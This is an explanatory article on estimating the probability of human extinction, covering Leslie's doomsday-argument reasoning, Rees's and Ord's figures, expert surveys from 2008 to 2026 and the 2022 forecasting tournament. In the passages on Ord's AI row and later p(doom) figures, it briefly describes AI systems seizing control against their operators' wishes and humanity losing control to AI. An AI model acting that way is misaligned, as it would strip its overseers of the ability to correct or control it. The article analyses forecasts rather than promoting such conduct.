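# Estimating the probability of human extinction: expert figures, surveys and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

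## Estimates by single authors: Leslie, Rees and Ord

Since the 1990s philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate the chance that humanity will die out or suffer a disaster from which it never recovers. There are no past cases to count, so the estimates come from the judgement of individual authors, polls of experts and forecasting tournaments that pay for accuracy. Individual authors came first, and three of them still supply the most quoted figures. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

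### Event, date and kind of probability

Leslie, Rees and Ord answered different questions, so their figures cannot simply be ranked. Anyone making such an estimate has to choose an event, a date and a kind of probability.

Extinction is the death of all humans, though the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran a large tournament on these questions in 2022, also counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe is broader. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, notes that it can take the form of extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. FRI defines a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Global and existential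 catastrophes overlap only partly. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might kill comparatively few people and still be an existential catastrophe.

Dates can be put on a common scale with a little arithmetic. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T, and so the chance that the event happens at some point in those T years is

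P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

Leslie's 30% over 500 years comes to about 0.07% a year, or 7% a century. Ord's one in six per century comes to about 0.18% a year, more than twice Leslie's rate, even though 30% is the larger number. These yearly rates are only for comparison, since the risk need not be constant. Ord thinks the present danger is unusually high and cannot last many centuries, because humanity will either bring it under control or succumb to it.

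Comparisons of these estimates often include a figure of 0.1% a year from the Stern Review, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern's team assumed this figure rather than estimating it, because they needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future people in their economic model. They held that the only good reason to discount it was the possibility that those people would never exist, and used 0.1% as the annual chance of that. Writers who cite the Stern Review for a one-in-ten chance of extinction this century are relying on this assumption, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century.

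These estimates are all subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen, rather than measured frequencies. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. It also matters whether the author is describing the risk if nobody acts or the risk after allowing for what people will probably do about it.

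### Leslie and the doomsday argument

Leslie explained how he reached his figure in a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), published a month before the book. He writes that he was at first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. He calls this a "guesstimate", though not a baseless one, and describes the dangers behind it. Nuclear weapons remained after the Soviet Union collapsed and were spreading. An aggressor might release an engineered disease and find that its own vaccine failed. Warming might release methane, which would cause more warming. Myxomatosis, when it first reached Australia, killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits, and Leslie wondered whether a similar disease could strike humans. He also considered accidents in particle accelerators, self-replicating nanomachines (two or three centuries off, he thought), and computers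 that overtake their makers, perhaps with the approval of some of the people building them.

The article attaches no separate probability to any of these. The engineer Ronald Bracewell objected to this in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his 1996 review of the book for Times Higher Education. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%, and instead told readers what he felt "inclined to say". Bracewell replied that actuaries combine risks of death all the time. He was right about the mathematics, since multiplying the chances of surviving each danger and subtracting the product from one gives a total below 100%, however long the list.

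The figure rose from 5% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised in the 1980s and the astrophysicist Richard Gott later found independently. About one in ten of all humans ever born are alive now. If humanity ends soon, people alive today hold a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of human births, but if it goes on to fill the galaxy, they are among the very earliest, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter and Leslie conclude that everyone should raise their estimate of the probability of an early end.

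Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives the calculation, taking some 60 billion births so far. Suppose that only two futures are possible, one with 200 billion humans in all and one with 200 trillion. Treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of having your particular place in the order of births is then 1,000 times greater in the short future than in the long one. Put in Leslie's 5% as the starting probability of the short future, and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

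0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

A 5% risk therefore becomes a 98% risk without any new facts about bombs or germs. The result still depends on the starting figure. *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, illustrates this with a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. If about 100 healthy people in every 10,000 also test positive, someone who tests positive has a less than 1% chance of being ill. Likewise, someone who initially gave the short future one chance in 100,000 would end up at only about 1%.

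Leslie raises his estimate to 40% in the article, not to 98%. In the book he puts the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which is the source of the 30% risk usually attributed to him. In *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, Smith (1998) reports that Leslie privately gave him estimates of 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it. Leslie said he went no higher because he thought the universe might well be indeterministic. If the future is undetermined, there is not yet a fact about how many humans there will be, and it is much less clear what population a person alive today could be a random draw from.

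Without the doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate is not 30% but 5% in 500 years, or about 1% a century. He could not calculate how much the argument should raise it. Moving from 5% to 30% means treating one's place in the order of births as evidence that favours an early end by about eight to one, and moving to 40% means about thirteen to one. In Olum's example the ratio is a thousand to one. Leslie's ratios are lower because he allows for indeterminism, and in early 1996 he published two versions of that allowance within weeks of each other. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still held that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the five centuries.

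Many philosophers reject the argument altogether. Olum objects that a long-lived humanity also contains more people, which gives each of us a greater chance of existing in the first place. Weighting each future by its number of people, before considering birth order, cancels the factor of 1,000 exactly, so a probability of 5% stays at 5%. In his supporting thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, Leslie's reasoning makes heads 99% likely, while Olum's leaves it at one half. Olum also points to a bizarre consequence of the doomsday argument. Suppose a nearby star will probably explode, and humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does. An explosion would then put people now living among the very earliest humans, so by Leslie's logic the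 resolution makes the explosion unlikely, even though it cannot affect the star. Olum's approach is awkward too, because anyone who adopts it must favour whichever theory implies the most observers before looking at any evidence.

Gott's version gives a very different result because it counts years instead of births. If the present is a random moment in the life of a species 200,000 years old, there is a 95% chance that the species has between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left. By the same reasoning, the chance of extinction within 500 years is about 0.25%. The choice between counting births and counting years changes the answer here far more than any of the dangers on Leslie's list.

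### Rees's even odds

Rees's figure needs less explanation and suffers more misquotation. His sentence, as Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes it, is that "the odds are no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation" will last out the century. A civilisation can fall while billions of people live on, as the end of Rome showed on a smaller scale. Yet popular accounts regularly restate this as a 50% chance of extinction by 2100. The title of the British edition cannot have helped, and still less its subtitle, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-first Century?*

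If Rees's 50% referred to extinction, it would imply a risk of about 0.7% a year, ten times Leslie's rate. But it refers to the end of "our present civilisation", and Rees does not specify how much would have to collapse for that to count as gone, so the two figures can't be clearly compared. Tickell, who admired the book, had more faith in human ingenuity than Rees did. Because Rees did not break the 50% into parts, it is hard to see what else either of them could have argued about.

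### Ord's table

In Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, Ord gives his best estimate of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
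| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
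| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

The rows here can be combined as Bracewell wanted. If they are independent, the total is about 18%, close to Ord's one in six. Four rows account for nearly all of that total, and removing AI alone lowers it to about 9%.

The estimates of natural risk have the firmest support. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been about 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 82%. A natural risk much above 1 in 1,000 therefore fits the record badly. The inference is somewhat weaker because any species that can examine its own record must have survived so far, but the fossil record of other species supports the same conclusion. As Aird notes, the argument applies better to extinction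 than to collapse or dystopia. It also works poorly for pandemics, since air travel has changed how diseases spread, so Ord excludes "naturally" arising pandemics from his total for natural risk.

No such record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, and the estimates in those rows rest on judgement. For AI, Ord began from what he took to be the typical view among researchers, that there is a roughly even chance of AI surpassing humans in all areas within the century. In interviews he has put the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at about one in five, and multiplying the two gives about one in ten. He justifies the one in five by arguing that humans control the planet through their mental abilities, so systems with greater abilities could displace them, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems share human values.

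Ord meant the estimates in his table to be right only to an order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Tripling every estimate would raise the total to about 47%, and dividing each by three would lower it to about 6%. His total of one in six also assumes that humanity will respond to these dangers to some degree, and he said that figures for business as usual would be substantially higher.

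Aird finds even the factor of three surprisingly confident for a subject like this. A reader of his post replied that it was only another way of stating the claim about orders of magnitude, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. This explanation fits most of the table, but Ord did not round 1 in 30 or 1 in 50 to a power of ten, and these are among the most important rows.

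Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics has drawn detailed criticism. For a pathogen to end humanity, it must be biologically possible, someone must be able to build it, someone must build and release it, public health measures must fail everywhere, and medicine must fail too. Five such steps in sequence would each need about an even chance to produce a 1 in 30 risk. The biological requirement alone looks hard to meet. The deadliest readily transmissible infection, Zaire ebolavirus, kills about 90% of those infected, but leaving fewer than 7,000 people alive would take a death rate above 99.9999%. Ord cites experiments in which a lethal bird flu became transmissible between ferrets through the air, but none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

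Part of this criticism does not apply to Ord's estimate, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Collapse needs far fewer deaths, and a century leaves time for many attempts, so a single pass through the five steps understates the risk. Ord also bases his case on the next hundred years of biotechnology, with ever more people able to use it, and ferret experiments from 2012 provide little evidence about that. The critics have a good point about defence, since the same advances help the far larger number of people working on vaccines and detection. The historical record does not show which effect will be larger, and estimates of 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000 both seem defensible.

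The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint about climate change in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. Ord considers the ways warming might end humanity, such as a runaway greenhouse effect, and finds none of them likely, yet still puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. Thorstad asks what supports that number. It may reflect mechanisms nobody has thought of and caution about a climate humans have never lived in. These are reasons not to put the risk at zero, but they hardly explain why it should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Removing climate change would lower Ord's total of one in six by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

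Aird was surprised that the estimates for unforeseen and "other" dangers were roughly 33 and 20 times the risk from nuclear war, respectively. A large estimate for unforeseen dangers is partly defensible, because anyone listing the threats to humanity in 1920 would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and, very probably, AI. But nobody can check such an estimate threat by threat, because the threats it covers have not been identified.

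Critics pointed out that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field, with inflated hopes in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. Progress since 2020 has largely answered that objection, which concerns whether highly capable systems will arrive. It has not settled Ord's estimate of a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if they do. The scope of the row is also unclear. Aird could not tell whether "unaligned" covers only systems that seize control against their operators' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious operator or cause harm by mistake while trying to help. If Ord left some of these out, he may put the total risk from AI above one in ten.

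In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He did not publish a new table of estimates.

### Individual figures in 2025 and 2026

Since then, most new figures from individuals have concerned AI alone, under the informal name p(doom), and few come with a book-length argument. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gave no number but thinks such an outcome much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others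 include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave an estimate that specifies both the event and the date. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and his own estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade", as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported. On the common scale, 10% over a decade is just over 1% a year. That is nearly six times Ord's rate for all dangers combined, even though Hubinger's estimate is for a narrower event. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) noted that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

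Other people's statements were soon confused with his. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not necessarily kill everyone, and Christiano's quoted words do not mention extinction, although the headline does.

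The clearest case of this drift is the 25% estimate given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked him on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), which the article explains as the probability that things go wrong with AI, and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", without specifying a date. The question gives some support to reading the 25% as extinction, but his answer suggests a broader meaning. The two figures add up to 100%, so unless he was leaving out all middling outcomes, the 25% must include a good deal besides extinction.

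Within a year, Amodei's 25% figure had been reported in several different ways. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked it to job losses and security risks in its headline. According to the published summary of a later interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10% to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the original Axios report but described the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei had stated neither that event nor that deadline. FRI then compared the figure with the 2% chance its own expert panel gave for an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The experts may well be far less worried than Amodei, but the two numbers can't be used to measure the difference because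 they refer to different events.

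## Surveys of experts from 2008 to 2026

Polling many people makes an estimate less dependent on one author's temperament. It also adds new sources of error, because the result depends on who replies, how the question is worded and how people later describe the replies.

### The Oxford conference of July 2008

On 17–20 July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risk. In an informal survey, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers at three levels of severity.

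| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
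| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | n/a | n/a | **19%** |

The overall 19% comes to about 0.23% a year, somewhat above the rate implied by Ord's one in six, although Ord was estimating a broader event.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the published medians are too high. They do not state the number of respondents in the text. They also expected several biases to affect the answers, including unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a broad category is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come readily to mind, as they would have for participants at a four-day conference on catastrophes.

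One check is whether the separate causes add up to the total. Nuclear wars are already included in all wars, so that row drops out. If the remaining causes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.84

The combined risk is therefore about 16%, which leaves about three percentage points for causes not on the list. Respondents suggested several, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and physics experiments.

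Medians need not combine in this way, even though the fit looks good. If three respondents each put a different danger at 10% and the other two at zero, the median for every danger is zero, while the median for the total is 10%. The categories in the Oxford survey may also overlap more than the calculation allows. Nanotechnology weapons could be used in a war, yet their median for extinction is higher than the median for all wars. If those weapons are counted under war, the combined figure falls to about 12%, and the unlisted causes have to account for much more.

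The median for AI is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Taken literally, this means that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. The respondents apparently thought an AI disaster would either stay fairly limited or kill everyone, though the published medians cannot show how many individuals held that view.

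### Who answers

People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are unlikely to be typical of experts. Later surveys of AI researchers tried to avoid this problem by inviting researchers from across the profession. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

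Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the simplest version of the question, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the average view of AI researchers.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a similar question of a very different group, the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk, roughly ten times the researchers' median, and in the 60–80% range about an hour later.

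Selection probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it, since few people go to a talk with that title unless the subject already worries them. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption the 2023 survey did not include. They also had people choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number, and those who were unsure may have picked the middle range, 40–60%. The event also took place more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI. The shift during the evening is easier to interpret. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

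Critics suspect that worried people are also overrepresented in Grace's surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 results in connection with effective altruism, which critics accuse of neglecting the present harms of AI for speculative ones. The suspicion is reasonable, since only 15% of those invited took part. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

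This makes it unlikely that the 5% came from respondents who were already strongly worried. It also weakens the 5% as expert opinion, because the lowest category of prior thought included people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all. *Thousands of AI Authors* describes its respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace replies that researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so ignorance does not seem to raise or lower the number.

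Other surveys of similar researchers have given lower figures. A 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, against 5% in Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Although Grace's median stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, the mean for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while respondents came to expect machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner.

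The 2023 survey remains a standard source for researchers' estimates of extinction risk. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used it for its human comparison. Grace's FAQ lists the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon". Newer polls have also covered policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change.

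### How the question is worded

Grace's team gave different versions of the extinction question to random groups of respondents. One version asked about future AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment. Another asked about the same outcome caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event. Describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine. Adding a deadline of 100 years to the broader question left the median at 5%.

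The same researchers were just as inconsistent about dates. They gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation better only by 2116. Those two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The answers also depended on the format of the question. Respondents who named a year for each of several fixed probabilities gave the first milestone a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years.

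FRI found a much larger effect in a survey of the public, which it reported with the results of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). When FRI asked for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In another version, FRI first listed some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

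FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show which mattered. Either could have influenced people, since a request for a percentage suggests numbers between 1 and 99 and a list of freak accidents suggests very small ones. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind and let the question guide their answer, so there is no good reason to treat one in 15 million as what the public really believes.

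FRI did not run the experiment on experts, and Grace doubts that it undermines her surveys. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many of her respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as misstatements of a tiny probability. She also says that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect.

Her argument works well against rounding, but less well against the possibility that a researcher with no firm view picks 5% because it sounds like a small percentage. Experts who have considered the matter should be harder to sway than the public, but how much harder is unknown. An effect thousands of times weaker than the one FRI found could still turn 5% into 0.05%. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be cheap and would help more than another large survey in the usual format.

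### How the answers are reported

FRI made a mistake of its own in November 2025, when it published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel, which started in June 2025, regularly polls more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. According to the original report, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI could outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer.

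FRI had actually asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 25%, although her own probability of rapid progress is close to zero. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, distinguishes three quantities for which even a perfect reasoner could give different answers: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that the panel will vote for it, and the share of the panel that will do so. After readers pointed out the problem, FRI changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

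The word "catastrophe" can cause similar confusion because surveys define it differently. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in September 2026 that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that the MIT survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP used FRI's definition of a global catastrophe, which requires about 800 times as many deaths as the MIT threshold.

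Grace's results also lose part of their meaning when people shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". She warns that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

### LEAP's ninth wave

LEAP asked directly about catastrophe in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the risk overall and under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI were as follows.

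| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress thus raises the estimated risk fivefold for both 2050 and 2100. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective measures first. Weighting the slow and rapid rows by the vote shares from LEAP's first report would repeat the mistake FRI had just corrected.

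The median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% overall and 15% if AI progress is rapid. Removing the AI risk, assuming it is independent of the other risks, leaves between 5% and 6% in both cases. The experts therefore seem to expect rapid progress to increase the danger from AI but leave the other dangers about the same, although medians are again a weak basis for this calculation. Some panellists rejected separating AI from the other risks, arguing that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

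The 5% for AI by 2100 is the same as the median in the 2008 Oxford conference survey for AI killing a billion people, a threshold close to FRI's tenth of humanity. But the two surveys questioned very different people, and AI progressed for eighteen years between them. The match is probably a coincidence, or a sign that people readily choose 5% for a serious but unlikely danger.

FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for these catastrophes, but it does for a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability of that at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

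Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had rated the risk of extinction from AI far lower than experts did.

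## The 2022 tournament and the disagreement over AI

The Oxford survey and Grace's surveys collected people's numbers without making them defend those numbers to anyone who disagreed. The XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, put people who disagreed on the same teams and offered them money for accuracy and for good arguments. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some of FRI's posts give these two numbers the wrong way round.)

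### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, described the recruitment in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI approached people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI recruited the most experts for AI because it had the most questions, with 32 AI experts compared with about ten specialists in nuclear war.

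Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. He suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and didn't expect to enjoy the questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts in private, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. FRI next merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words in total.

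For the short-range questions FRI held prize money in escrow, to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a penalty of

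q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 30%, reporting 30% costs her 0.21 on average and reporting 50% costs her 0.25. FRI also paid cash prizes for persuasion, which went to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted the most useful.

### Reciprocal scoring

A proper scoring rule can be applied only once the outcome is known, and few people will work harder in 2022 for a small payment in 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) listed slow feedback among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

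*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organisers divide good forecasters into two separate teams. Each person's prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Suppose that median is 3%. A forecaster who wrote 2% missed by one percentage point and one who wrote 5% missed by two, so the second gets a quarter of the first's prize.

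This might not bring out the truth, since everyone could win by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and Monrad's team illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win if all three answers match, whichever number they pick, and lose otherwise. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the serious modelling, their best chance of winning is to do it too and arrive at 500 million.

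That solution assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer and that forecasters don't expect each other to be biased. An expert who thinks superforecasters are too relaxed about AI maximises her prize by predicting their low number, even though she believes it is false. Private information is a similar problem, because a fact that nobody else knows won't affect the other team's median. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

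In one direct test of the method, Karger's team randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups and gave them questions that would soon resolve. The first group was not rewarded for accuracy, the second was rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and the third had to predict what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. It is unknown whether this result would hold for forecasts of events in 2100.

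For each long-range risk, participants in the XPT gave their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions earned money, but the published results mainly use participants' own beliefs. Participants therefore had no direct financial reason to get the XPT's best-known figures right, although they had spent months on the subject.

### The results

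The headline medians appeared in July 2023, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table adds the figures for particular causes.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
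| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

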